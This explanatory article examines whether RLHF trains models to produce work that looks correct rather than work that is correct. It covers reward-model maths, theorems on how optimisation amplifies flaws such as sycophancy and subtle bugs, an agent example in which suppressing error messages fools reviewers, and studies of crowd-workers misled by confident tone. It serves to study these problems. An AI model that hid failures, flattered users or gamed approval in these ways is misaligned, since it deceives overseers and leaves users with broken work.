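# Whether RLHF rewards work that looks correct over work that is correct

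## How human approval becomes a training reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training an AI model to produce outputs that people approve of. Developers collect people's judgements of a model's outputs, train a second model to predict those judgements, and adjust the first model to produce outputs that the second model scores highly. The method suits goals that nobody can write down as a formula, such as giving a helpful answer or writing a good summary. It did much to make OpenAI's ChatGPT pleasant to use, and companies still train their assistants with it, alongside newer methods.

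Critics see a flaw in using human approval as a training reward. Reviewers can judge only what they notice, and they often have a few minutes or less, so a wrong answer that looks right earns the same reward as a right one. Training might therefore favour work that looks correct over work that is correct. The result could be plausible falsehoods, skipped steps, and code that runs in a demonstration but breaks on unusual input. Whether this happens depends a good deal on how each step of the procedure works.

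### The training procedure

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the method that later work on chatbots started from. The researchers wanted to turn GPT-3, a language model that continued whatever text it received, into InstructGPT, which follows instructions. OpenAI hired 40 contractors after a screening test. The contractors wrote examples of good answers, which the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate. Then the contractors ranked several model outputs for the same prompt, and the researchers trained a reward model on these rankings, which covered 33,000 prompts. A reward model takes a prompt and an output and returns one number that predicts how much people will approve of the output.

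In the last stage, the model in training, called the policy, answered another 31,000 prompts. A reinforcement learning algorithm raised the probability of answers with high predicted approval. Human judgement entered only through the reward model, because having people grade all these answers would take too much time. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an earlier experiment in which a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 human judgements. The judgements took one person less than an hour, while the robot practised for about 70 simulated hours.

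To turn choices into scores, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, gives it in this form for two answers with scores $r_A$ and $r_B$:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

The left-hand side is the probability that a reviewer prefers A. Suppose a prompt requests a function that averages a list of numbers. Answer A divides the sum by the length in one tidy line, but crashes on an empty list. Answer B handles the empty list, but is three lines longer and has a clumsier explanation. If the reward model scores A at 2 and B at 1, the formula gives $7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72) \approx 0.73$, so the model predicts that 73 reviewers in 100 would pick A. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same prediction, because the formula depends only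 on the difference between the scores.

Training works backward from the recorded choices to the scores. The loss for each choice is the negative logarithm of the probability the reward model had assigned to it. In this example, the loss is 0.31 if the reviewer picked A and 1.31 if the reviewer picked B. Training adjusts the scores to reduce the average loss. If nine reviewers in ten pick A, the best-fitting gap between the scores is $\ln 9$, about 2.2. The empty list affects this calculation only if it changed a reviewer's choice.

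In *Lecture 2* of the accompanying course, Lambert calls the formula a useful approximation, "not a law of nature". One weakness, clear early on, is that it doesn't allow for careless slips when one option is much better. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of video clips one to two seconds long, and the average reply took three to five seconds. Because people who answer that fast will sometimes slip, the researchers assumed a 10% chance that any given answer was random. This corrects for careless slips, which largely cancel out over thousands of comparisons, but not for a mistake that most reviewers share. A shared mistake enters the scores as if it were a preference.

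The final ingredient is a penalty for straying. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, an early application to language models, is where *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) introduces the term $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi, \rho)$ to keep the policy from moving too far from the original model. Lambert writes the whole objective as

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x, y)\right] - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)$$

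where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the output, $\pi$ the policy and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ its starting point. The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and the developer chooses $\beta$. A large $\beta$ holds the policy close to where it began. A small one leaves it free to chase reward, which is to say that it raises the optimisation pressure.

Suppose the starting model produces the two earlier answers, A and B, equally often, and the score gap is still 1. The best policy under the objective produces A 73% of the time with $\beta = 1$ and 98% of the time with $\beta = 0.25$. At the lower value, the policy almost always produces the answer that roughly three in four reviewers prefer, even though it crashes on an empty list.

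### Correctness, approval and the trained reward

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three quantities that are often confused when people talk loosely about "reward". True correctness is whether an output is right by a thorough standard, such as a full test suite or experts without a time limit. Approval is whether a reviewer accepts or prefers the output after whatever checking they actually do. The trained reward is the number that the policy maximises. Establishing true correctness takes too much work to do at scale. Optimising approval directly is also impractical, because a person would have to look at every output, so training uses the trained reward as an automatic substitute.

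Reviewers can approve incorrect work or reject correct work when they run out of time, lack the expertise, or take a shortcut such as trusting an assertive tone. The reward model can also misjudge what reviewers would approve, because it is trained on a limited set of comparisons. A policy under strong optimisation pressure will produce outputs unlike any in that set, and some will get high scores that no reviewer would endorse. A policy is reward hacking when it raises its reward through either kind of error without doing the task better. The two kinds of error do not necessarily add up, though. A reward model fitted to many people's judgements averages out individual mistakes, and it may track correctness better than one hurried reviewer does.

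The fix depends on which gap is at fault. If the reward model predicts reviewers' preferences wrongly, people can see that the outputs are bad, reject them, and supply new comparisons. More comparisons from the same reviewers won't help if the reviewers themselves are fooled, because the new comparisons will contain the same error.

### How the worry developed

The best-known example of fooled reviewers dates from 2017, at the start of modern RLHF. OpenAI and DeepMind trained a simulated robot hand to grasp an object, with people judging its attempts on video. The hand moved between the camera and the object without grasping it, which looked like a grasp from the single camera angle. Reviewers approved the movement, so training produced more of it. The researchers solved this particular problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to help reviewers estimate depth, without changing the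 learning method. This is one anecdote, with no count of how often such things happened, but it shows that reviewers can approve incorrect behavior even when nothing in the system intends to deceive them.

Paul Christiano, the 2017 paper's first author, applied the same worry to whole societies in a 2019 essay, *What failure looks like*. Its first half, "You get what you measure", contrasts goals that are easy to measure with related goals that are hard to measure. For example, it is easier to measure whether someone has been persuaded than whether they have been helped to work out what is true, and easier to measure whether they feel less uncertain than whether they know more. Christiano argues that people have always found measurable goals easier to pursue, and that machine learning will widen the difference because it can try an enormous number of strategies and keep whatever scores well.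 He expects people to notice such failures and improve their measures for a while, as happened with the white lines, but thinks this will eventually become too hard for them. The essay offers no experiments to support this forecast.

In August 2024, when RLHF was already a standard part of chatbot training, the former OpenAI researcher Andrej Karpathy complained in a post, *RLHF is just barely RL*, that the reward model is a "vibe check". It approximates what looks good to people, he argued, rather than measuring whether a problem has been solved. He contrasted this with AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which trained on winning games. He thought it would have made little progress worth noting if it had trained on people's opinions of which board position looked nicer.

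Karpathy's post names two faults in RLHF. One is that judging by vibes may mislead, as with the robot hand. The other, which he considers much worse, is that the policy soon finds nonsense that the reward model scores highly, such as the word "the" repeated many times. No reviewer would accept that reply, so the second fault is a mismatch between the reward model and human judgement, and is not evidence about whether people prefer work that looks correct. Karpathy also calls RLHF a net benefit, because picking the best of several poems is much easier than writing a good one. That defence is sound where a reader can recognise quality on sight, but weaker for a program whose fault appears only on input that nobody tried.

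### Kinds of feedback

Annotator feedback comes from people a company pays to compare or grade outputs, usually under written instructions. Annotators can be careful if the company pays for care, but they didn't ask the question and don't bear the consequences of a wrong answer. Even when they are careful, Lambert points out, the answer they choose is only the best of those offered, and all of them may be wrong.

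Users of a product give explicit feedback when they rate an answer thumbs up or down, or choose between two answers side by side. OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025 after training that drew partly on thumbs ratings had left it excessively flattering. Implicit feedback comes from ordinary use. Midjourney, an image generator, offers several pictures for each request, and the user's selection can serve as training data. In a coding tool, the feedback is whether a programmer keeps an edit or undoes it. Users know what they wanted, which annotators have to guess, but a programmer who keeps an edit may just not have found a problem with it yet.

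Test-based reward replaces human judgement of the output with an automatic check, such as running unit tests on a program or comparing a mathematics answer with the known solution. A confident tone does not affect the result. However, incomplete tests miss some faults, and a policy can learn to pass the tests without solving the problem. Because test-based reward can also produce code that passes its checks and fails in use, such code is not in itself evidence against human feedback.

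Current models learn from a mixture of preference-based and test-based rewards, and Lambert describes how the proportions have changed. Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024, used about a million preference pairs and then a small round of test-based training on some 10,000 prompts. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, relied mainly on large-scale training on checkable problems and finished with a round that combined such problems with reward models of general preference. Several 2026 recipes train separate specialists for different domains and then merge their skills into a single model. The leading companies do not publish full details, and Lambert adds that outsiders do not know how much of the preference data now comes from AI judges. So when a deployed assistant writes convincing but broken code, an observer cannot tell from the code which reward encouraged it, or whether any reward did,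 since the model may have picked up the habit from the text it first trained on.

### Three separate claims

The charge that RLHF rewards looks over substance contains at least three claims, and evidence for one does little for the others.

According to the plausibility claim, reviewers approve of wrong answers that look right, so training makes wrong answers more convincing. The key measure is the false positive rate, the share of wrong outputs that reviewers judge to be correct. Wen and colleagues state in advance that the claim would be supported if approval rose out of proportion to correctness and reviewers made more errors, including false positives. Evidence against the claim would be that approval and correctness rose together and the remaining errors were no harder to catch. However, the false positive rate can also rise because a better model solves the easy problems and leaves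 its errors on the hard ones, where reviewers struggle anyway. Wen and colleagues therefore compute the rate only on questions that the model gets wrong both before and after RLHF.

It is doubtful that RLHF always rewards work that looks correct over work that is correct. Ouyang and colleagues found that their contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. InstructGPT models were also more accurate on tasks where the answer should stick to a supplied text, making things up in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Some of these gains may have come from the examples the contractors wrote rather than from their rankings, though, since GPT-3 had trained on neither.

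Another claim concerns effort, and holds that reviewers who see only a result will reward the shorter path to it, so the policy stops reading the whole file, checking the source or running the program. This claim would gain support if training on approval reduced the work behind outputs of the same apparent quality, and if reviewers failed to mark the shortcut down. Evidence that reviewers penalise skipped steps, or that the reward favours more work, would count against it. Word count is not a reliable measure of effort, since a long answer may have very little work behind it. Lambert also lists verbosity among the known biases of preference data, which is a problem for interpreting "shorter path" as "fewer words".

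One argument is that reviewers do not test edge cases (unusual but valid inputs, such as an empty list or a very large number), so the reward never reflects them. Jamie Twiss has made a version of this argument about coding assistants that learn from what users accept. A pilot study by Wen and colleagues gives the premise some support. Reviewers wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program and avoided complex inputs such as large integers, while the benchmark had an average of 34 tests per problem. Showing that training on approval causes edge-case failures would take more evidence. Programs would have to pass the reviewers' tests but fail the full suite more often after that training than before, and adding the harder tests to the reward should make this less common. If models trained without human reviewers show the same faults just as often, approval is probably not the cause.

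Leaving a behaviour unrewarded also doesn't punish it. If nobody tries the empty list, the reward is the same however the program handles it, and the KL penalty favours whatever the starting model did. Training on approval makes the handling of edge cases worse only if handling them has a drawback that reviewers do notice, like the three extra lines in answer B.

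## What theory predicts when approval is optimised

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benade and Procaccia (2026) work out when training on approval makes a flaw more common, even one that no reviewer notices. They study sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy, but most of their mathematics holds for any flaw.

### How training reweights a model's outputs

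The training objective, reward minus a penalty for straying from the starting model, has an exact best solution. For a prompt $x$, the best policy takes the probability of each output $y$ under the base policy (the model before this stage of training) and multiplies it by $e^{\beta r(x,y)}$, where $r$ is the reward:

$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z}$$

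$Z$ is the average of $e^{\beta r}$ under the base policy, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. $\beta$ measures optimisation pressure, so a larger $\beta$ means harder training. It is the reciprocal of the penalty weight that Lambert also calls $\beta$, so a penalty weight of 0.2 corresponds to $\beta = 5$ here.

This formula gives the earlier shares for answer A of 73% at a pressure of 1 and 98% at a pressure of 4. Reweighting makes some outputs more common and others rarer, but it never adds an output that the base policy could not produce.

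Now take any yes-or-no property of an output, such as crashing on an empty list, and let $g$ be 1 for outputs that have it and 0 for the rest. Shapira and colleagues prove that training changes the share of outputs with this property by

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{base}}\left(g,\, e^{\beta r}\right)}{Z} = \frac{p\,(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z}$$

where $p$ is the property's share under the base policy, $m_1$ is the average of $e^{\beta r}$ among base outputs that have the property, and $m_0$ is the average among those that lack it. A covariance is positive when two quantities tend to be high together, so the property spreads exactly when $m_1$ exceeds $m_0$. It makes no difference why those outputs score well. Crashes on empty lists will spread if the programs that crash are tidier on average and reviewers like tidy programs, even if no reviewer has ever seen a crash.

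At low pressure, $e^{\beta r}$ is close to $1 + \beta r$, so the property spreads if outputs that have it earn a higher mean reward than outputs that lack it. At higher pressure the mean is a less reliable guide, because the exponential gives increasing weight to the highest scores. Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which the direction reverses. As an illustration, suppose half of a model's answers agree with a user's mistake and all score 1. The other half correct the mistake, and one correction in ten is excellent and scores 3, while the rest score 0. Agreeing answers have the higher mean, 1 against 0.3, so light training makes them more common, and they reach 55% at $\beta = 0.5$. At $\beta = 2$ the excellent corrections receive most of the weight, and agreement falls to 15%.

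Developers can also optimise for approval without changing the model. In best-of-N sampling, they generate $N$ answers to a prompt and keep the one that a reward model scores highest. If no scores tie, this changes the share of outputs with property $g$ by $N\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{base}}(g, U^{N-1})$, where $U$ is the fraction of base outputs that score below a given output. Only the ranking of the scores matters, not their size. With two samples, a property spreads if outputs that have it beat outputs that lack it more than half the time. In the case above, agreeing answers beat the others 90% of the time, so picking the better of two raises agreement from 50% to 70%. Picking the best of 20 instead lowers it to 36%, because a batch of that size usually contains an excellent correction.

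*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) makes the same point about automatic prompt-writing. If a scorer rewards length without checking correctness, training can make answers longer, selection can keep the long ones, and a prompt optimiser can add an instruction to elaborate. Staying close to the base policy is only a partial defence, because the scorer may already be badly wrong about the base policy's outputs.

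### Three kinds of program

An example with invented figures shows what the formula implies for code. Suppose 40% of a base policy's programs are correct, 20% are subtly wrong, failing only on unusual input, and 40% are obviously wrong. Reviewers approve 90% of the correct programs, 80% of the subtly wrong ones and 10% of the obviously wrong ones. Suppose also that the reward is the approval rate, so the reward model predicts the reviewers perfectly and every mistake in the reward comes from the reviewers.

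At $\beta = 5$ the multipliers are $e^{4.5} = 90.0$ for correct programs, $e^{4} = 54.6$ for subtly wrong ones and $e^{0.5} = 1.65$ for obviously wrong ones. Multiplying them by the base shares gives 36.0, 10.9 and 0.66. Dividing each by their total, 47.6, gives new shares of 75.7% correct, 22.9% subtly wrong and 1.4% obviously wrong.

The share of correct programs has nearly doubled, but 94% of the remaining errors are subtle, up from a third before training. The false positive rate has risen from 33% to 76%, although no reviewer has become less careful. Even so, the number of wrong programs that reviewers approve has fallen slightly, from 20 to 18.5 per 100 written, and the share of approved programs that are correct has risen from 64% to 79%. A critic and a defender of RLHF could both cite accurate figures from this training run.

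The outcome is much worse if reviewers approve correct programs slightly less often than subtly wrong ones. That could happen if a careful program looks fussy, or if it stops to warn about input the reviewer hadn't considered. The table shows the shares when reviewers approve 90%, 80% or 70% of correct programs, with the other two approval rates unchanged.

| Approval of correct programs | Pressure $\beta$ | Correct | Subtly wrong | Obviously wrong |
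|---|---|---|---|---|
| any | 0 (base policy) | 40.0% | 20.0% | 40.0% |
| 90% | 5 | 75.7% | 22.9% | 1.4% |
| 90% | 20 | 93.7% | 6.3% | 0.0% |
| 80% | 5 | 65.4% | 32.7% | 2.0% |
| 80% | 20 | 66.7% | 33.3% | 0.0% |
| 70% | 5 | 53.4% | 44.0% | 2.7% |
| 70% | 20 | 21.3% | 78.7% | 0.0% |

When reviewers approve 80% of correct programs, they cannot tell those programs from subtly wrong ones. Training still helps because it removes the obvious errors. But as with the untested empty list, correct and subtly wrong programs keep their original ratio of two to one, however strongly developers optimise for approval.

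If reviewers approve 70% of correct programs and 80% of subtly wrong ones, a developer might not notice the problem for some time. Correctness rises from 40% to a peak of about 55% near $\beta = 3.5$, then falls, and beyond about $\beta = 11$ it is lower than before training. The low-pressure condition does not predict this fall, because correct programs still earn a higher mean reward (0.7) than wrong programs as a group (0.33). The fall occurs because the subtly wrong programs have the highest approval rate of all. Somebody who tested only lightly trained versions would see an improvement and might reasonably expect more of it.

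In *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), the economist Joshua Gans reaches the same exponential formula in a different way. Gans proves that RLHF raises quality when the objective is stable and the reward agrees with it, but can amplify the error when the learned reward departs from true quality. The 90% and 70% rows are small examples of these two results.

### From reviewers' choices to a biased reward

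The example took approval rates as given, but reward models usually learn from choices between pairs of answers. Shapira and colleagues therefore ask which patterns of choice give answers with a flaw a higher mean reward than answers without it. This depends on how reviewers choose in mixed pairs, where one answer has the flaw and the other doesn't. If $P$ is the probability that reviewers prefer the flawed answer in a mixed pair, the log-odds are $\ln\frac{P}{1-P}$, which is zero when $P$ is 50%, positive above and negative below. If the Bradley–Terry formula describes the reviewers correctly and the reward model has unlimited data, the average log-odds over mixed pairs equals the mean reward of answers with the flaw minus that of answers without it. A positive average means that light training will make the flaw more common.

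Light training can make flawed answers rarer even when reviewers prefer them most of the time. Suppose nine in ten sycophantic answers each beat a correction in 60% of comparisons, while the tenth encourages the user to do something dangerous and wins only 1%. Sycophantic answers then win 54% of comparisons overall. But their average log-odds is $0.9 \times 0.41 - 0.1 \times 4.60$, or about $-0.09$, so light training makes sycophancy rarer because a few decisive rejections outweigh many mild preferences. Reviewers are less likely to decisively reject an answer with a hidden bug, since they have to find the bug first.

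The Bradley–Terry formula assigns each answer a single score, but real preferences may not fit such scores. Shapira and colleagues give an example of four answers with circular preferences, in which reviewers prefer *b* to *d*, *d* to *c*, and *c* to *b*. The average log-odds favours the sycophantic answers by 0.32, yet the best-fitting scores favour the corrections by 0.07. The researchers prove that the sign of the average is still reliable when its size is large compared with the formula's error on mixed pairs.

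Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why people would prefer an answer that endorses a mistake. A reviewer may like the more supportive reply without sharing the user's belief, or may hold the same mistaken belief and mark the correction as wrong. If shared belief matters a lot, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, as happens when companies train on their users' ratings. The researchers conjecture this but do not test it.

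### Measuring the gap for sycophancy

The same researchers did test whether public reward models favour sycophancy. They took factual questions from SycophancyEval, a public test set, in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's reply with "Are you sure?" For each prompt they generated 128 responses, half with an instruction to support the user and half with an instruction to put accuracy first. They then scored the responses with three public reward models, which were trained on human preferences and ranged from about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters.

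On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the agreeing responses had a higher mean score than the corrections. This share was similar for all three reward models, so using a larger one did not help. It was slightly higher when the user challenged the model's reply. Because the rewards favoured the correction on most prompts, optimising for them should reduce sycophancy on more questions than it increases it, at least under light pressure.

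The researchers checked this prediction with best-of-N sampling, using a different model to write the answers. As $N$ grew, the selected answers became more sycophantic on prompts where the reward had favoured agreement and less sycophantic on the others. This is good evidence for the mechanism, because the researchers sorted the prompts before optimising anything. They also found that a model trained with reinforcement learning was more sycophantic overall than the version it started from, but they compared only one pair of models.

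The size of the gap is less certain than its direction. The agreeing and correcting responses came from different instructions, so they may have differed in warmth or confidence as well as accuracy. The test did not control for length or sentiment, and some of the measured preference for agreement may be a preference for an encouraging style. Commercial reward models are also often much larger than those tested.

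Only part of this work applies to hidden bugs. The reweighting formula, the covariance theorem, the best-of-N result and the log-odds condition hold for any yes-or-no flaw, because their proofs don't depend on the flaw being agreement. The explanations of why reviewers like the flaw are specific to sycophancy, as is the figure of 30–40%. Reviewers may enjoy being agreed with, but they have no similar reason to like a program that crashes on an empty list, so a reward gap in favour of such programs would have to come from some other feature of them.

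In theory, the remedy proposed by Shapira and colleagues also applies to any flaw. They subtract a penalty from the reward of every flawed output, and prove that a penalty of $\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}$ is just enough to stop the flaw from becoming more common while changing the trained policy as little as possible. To apply it, developers need a way to detect the flaw during training. Another model can often detect whether an answer agrees with the user. Detecting subtle bugs would require something like a thorough test suite, and a developer who had one could instead reward programs for passing it.

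### When reviewers see only part of the work

The reviewers in the three-program example could look at the whole program, but an AI agent that runs commands and browses the web does much of its work out of sight. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what models learn from RLHF when reviewers can see only part of the work.

In their model, a reviewer sees an observation $O(s)$, such as a log file, of the actual course of events $s$. The reviewer forms a belief about what might have produced that observation and judges it by its expected value:

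$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B\left(s' \mid O(s)\right) G(s')$$

$G(s')$ is the true value of a course of events, and $B(s' \mid O(s))$ is the probability that the reviewer assigns to it after seeing the log. Two courses of events that leave the same log get the same score, $G_{\text{obs}}$, however much they differ in value. If reviewers saw everything, RLHF could recover $G$ from their comparisons up to a constant, which is enough to find the best policy. When they see only the log, ordinary RLHF learns $G_{\text{obs}}$ and trains the policy to maximise it.

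In one example from Lang and colleagues, an agent installs graphics drivers and then tries to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running computations on its chips. Installing only the drivers is worth 1, and installing both is worth 11. If the CUDA installation fails with a visible error, the total is −4. The agent can also add a command that suppresses error messages, but a hidden failure is worth even less because users dislike concealment. Lang and colleagues don't specify the extra penalty. If it is 5, a hidden failure is worth −9.

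If a log mentions only the drivers, the agent may have stopped there, or it may have tried to install CUDA, failed and hidden the error. A reviewer who thinks there is a 30% chance of a hidden failure scores this log at $0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times (-9) = -2$, which is higher than the −4 for a visible failure. If the installation succeeds half the time, installing openly has an average true value of 3.5, and the reviewer's average score is also 3.5. Installing with errors suppressed has an average true value of only 1 but an average score of 4.5, so RLHF selects it.

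Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*, meaning that reviewers overestimate the policy's outcome by more than they would the best policy's, and the policy earns a higher apparent value. The definition does not require the model to have any intent. With these numbers, open installation scores higher only if the reviewer's suspicion exceeds 50%. For a concealment penalty of $r$, the threshold is $5/(5+r)$, so if users did not mind concealment in itself, its advantage would disappear only if the reviewer were completely certain of it.

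Greater suspicion from reviewers can also cause problems. Suppose that CUDA installs successfully only one time in five. Trying is now worth −1 on average, so the agent should stop after installing the drivers, which is worth 1. But a reviewer who is 60% sure that the resulting log hides a failure values it at −5. RLHF then selects the attempt that will probably fail, because a visible error proves that the agent hid nothing. Lang and colleagues call this *overjustification*. The policy gets worse results by acting in ways that make reviewers underestimate it less.

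In another of their examples, no level of trust produces the right behaviour. The agent installs the programming language Python and can then add NumPy, a library for numerical work. By default, a failed NumPy installation shows an error but a successful one shows nothing, so success looks exactly like skipping the step. If reviewers are trusting, the agent scores best by skipping NumPy. If they are doubtful, it scores best by printing a long log that users would rather not see. When installation succeeds half the time and the long log lowers the score by one point, skipping becomes the better choice once trust exceeds 30%. Installing NumPy quietly is the best behaviour, but it never looks best to reviewers, because it looks the same as skipping when it succeeds and worse when it fails.

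A theorem shows that at least one of the two failures must occur whenever the policy RLHF selects is not truly the best and the best policy does not look best to reviewers. For any policy, apparent value minus true value equals average overestimation minus average underestimation. The selected policy has a higher apparent value and a lower true value than the best one, so this difference is larger for the selected policy. Reviewers must therefore overestimate it more than the best one, underestimate it less, or both. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same log.

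Lang and colleagues also ran the examples as small simulations with an artificial reviewer. Behaviour switched exactly where the formula put the threshold in the CUDA example, and there were four exceptions in the NumPy example. These tests confirm the algebra but aren't evidence about how people behave. In a further test, the researchers gave the learning algorithm the reviewer's exact beliefs, and it found the best policy in three of four cases where ordinary RLHF had failed. It failed in the fourth because a successful CUDA installation leaves the same log whether the agent suppressed errors or not, so no number of comparisons can distinguish the values of the two. Developers would also struggle to obtain the reviewer's beliefs, because people rarely hold them in such explicit form.

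These predictions depend largely on the reviewer not knowing how the policy behaves. Lang and colleagues show that if a reviewer knew this and reasoned perfectly, average apparent value would equal true value, even if the reviewer had a poor view of the work. A reviewer who had learned that an agent always suppresses errors would not be fooled on average by a clean log. The researchers call this case unrealistic, and the policy keeps changing during training, so reviewers judge new behaviour by old expectations. But people who use the same tool for months do learn some of how it behaves, and a model that holds the reviewer's beliefs fixed leaves out this learning.

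*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) adapts a result that the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom proved in 1991, that employees paid for what their employer can measure shift effort away from what the employer cannot. In the adaptation, an AI model divides a fixed budget of effort among several aspects of quality, and the evaluation covers only some of them. Suppose ordinary input and edge cases matter equally, the return on each is proportional to the square root of the effort spent on it, and reviewers check only ordinary input. The ideal split is 50–50. If the reward and the true goal influence behaviour equally, and the reward gives ordinary input the same weight as the true goal does, the AI model spends 80% of its effort on ordinary input and 20% on edge cases.

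Wang and Huang expect the problem to grow as agents gain tools, because each interacting pair of tools adds something to check. Ten tools make 45 pairs, and twenty make 190. If developers expand their evaluation only in proportion to the number of tools, it covers a shrinking share of what can go wrong. How fast that share shrinks depends on how many pairs interact in ways that checking each tool separately would miss, a number that Wang and Huang assume in their model.

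Both these theorems compare the trained policy with an ideal one, not with the model before training, so they are limited evidence for the charge that RLHF makes work worse. In the effort example, if the model's total budget grew two and a half times, the 20% it spends on edge cases would equal what the ideal split of the old budget gave them. The model could therefore handle edge cases better than its predecessor while still giving them too small a share of its effort. The covariance theorem does compare the model before and after training, so it shows more directly what training changes.

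### What theory cannot settle

These results don't determine the size of the approval gaps, and the share of correct work in the three-program example depends almost entirely on them. Strong optimisation pressure produces 94% correct work when reviewers approve 90% of correct programs, but 21% when they approve 70%. Only measurements of real reviewers can show which case is closer to practice, and they have to compare correct work with subtly wrong work to be useful. A reviewer's overall accuracy would mostly reflect the easy task of rejecting obvious errors.

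The amount of pressure is also hard to quantify. The formula depends only on the product of $\beta$ and the reward, so doubling every score has the same effect as doubling $\beta$, and a value such as 5 is meaningless for a real system unless the scale of its rewards is known. Real training does not reach the exact solution either. Shapira and colleagues assume a reward model with unlimited data and a perfect optimiser, and they acknowledge that errors in either could change the predicted effect. The three-program example also omits outputs that fool only the reward model.

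Wang and Huang call reward hacking a structural equilibrium rather than a correctable bug. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how evaluations fail, is more cautious. It says that as the measured reward rises, true performance may rise, stay the same or fall, depending on the data, the objective and the test. The three-program example supports the cautious view, since changing a single approval rate by 20 percentage points turns a large improvement into a large loss.

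## What human judges and reward models prefer

Researchers can measure the gap between approval and correctness without training a policy. They show people or a reward model a correct answer and a convincing wrong one, and count how often each is rated higher.

### Early experiments on human judges

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested whether people can tell a persuasive falsehood from a correction. They collected 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that all rivers flow north to south. For each one, a language model wrote one paragraph refuting it and 4,096 endorsing it. The researchers kept the endorsement that a reward model scored highest, so that it would be persuasive. Five crowd-workers, instructed not to look anything up, judged each pair, which gave 1,330 judgements.

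The workers usually preferred the refutation, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. The researchers measured difficulty by the probability that Claude 2, an Anthropic model, assigned to the misconception being true. Some of the hardest items are debatable, such as the claim that vegan diets can prevent chronic disease, so choosing the endorsement was not always a mistake. Because the workers had not stated the misconceptions themselves, the experiment mostly measures whether they could spot a falsehood, not whether they liked being agreed with.

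Sharma and colleagues also scored the paragraphs with the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. For 95% of the misconceptions, the endorsement scored higher than a bare correction such as "I don't think that's right." The full refutation is a fairer comparison, because a bare correction isn't very useful. The refutation usually scored higher than the endorsement, but at the hardest level the endorsement still scored higher 45% of the time.

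A wrong answer can also look right because it sounds confident. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, told five language models to answer either authoritatively or in a cautious, uncertain tone, and hid this instruction from the reviewers. Crowd-workers then marked each answer for factual errors. The researchers asked them to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but they typically spent less than three minutes on each pair of answers, based on their pay of 60p a pair and median earnings of just over £13 an hour. The researchers checked a sample more carefully themselves. The table gives the share of answers in which each group found a factual error, excluding refusals.

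| Tone of the answer | Crowd-workers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |

The two groups ranked the tones in opposite order. Crowd-workers reported the most errors in the cautious answers, which had the fewest. Even if every error they reported was real, they caught about one in eleven of the errors in authoritative answers, compared with more than half in cautious ones. The researchers checked about 60 answers per tone, so the difference between 24.6% and 12.5% is fewer than ten errors and could be partly chance. The crowd-workers' underestimate is too large to explain by chance.

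Other workers rated the same answers for overall quality, and their ratings correlated strongly with how assertive an answer sounded (0.68). This alone doesn't show that sounding assertive earns higher ratings, since good answers may also sound more assertive. In a related experiment with 900 answers, refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality rating most, while factual errors lowered it much less. But the error labels also came from crowd-workers, who miss most errors, so the small effect may reflect unnoticed errors more than raters' tolerance of errors.

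Hosking and colleagues also found that a general impression of quality affects judgements of accuracy. As an attention check, they sometimes showed workers an answer to a different question. The workers correctly marked it as irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors in it, even though its facts were no less accurate. Asking people to look for specific errors first made their overall ratings follow those errors more closely.

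### Programmers comparing answers and code

Programmers can run code to check it, which should make them harder to fool. Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023), in *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, compared ChatGPT's answers to 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, with the accepted human answers. ChatGPT, whose free version then used GPT-3.5, made an error in 52% of its answers. Twelve programmers, most of them students, compared a sample of the answers. They preferred the human answer 65% of the time and rated its correctness 4.4 out of 5, against 3.2 for ChatGPT's. But they failed to spot 39% of the wrong answers, and several attributed this to ChatGPT's thorough, readable explanations.

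When the programmers preferred ChatGPT's answer, it was wrong 77% of the time. But ChatGPT was wrong on five of the eight questions the researchers had picked, so if programmers had ignored correctness and covered the questions evenly, about 62.5% of the ChatGPT answers they preferred would still have been wrong. They preferred ChatGPT only about 20 times in total, so the difference is about three answers. Familiarity with the topic had no significant effect on whether people missed errors, but a study of twelve people could only have detected a large effect.

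The models in these 2023 experiments are long out of date, and newer ones make fewer and different mistakes. The experiments also differ in how freely judges could check answers, from a ban on fact-checking to permission to run the code, so their error rates are not comparable.

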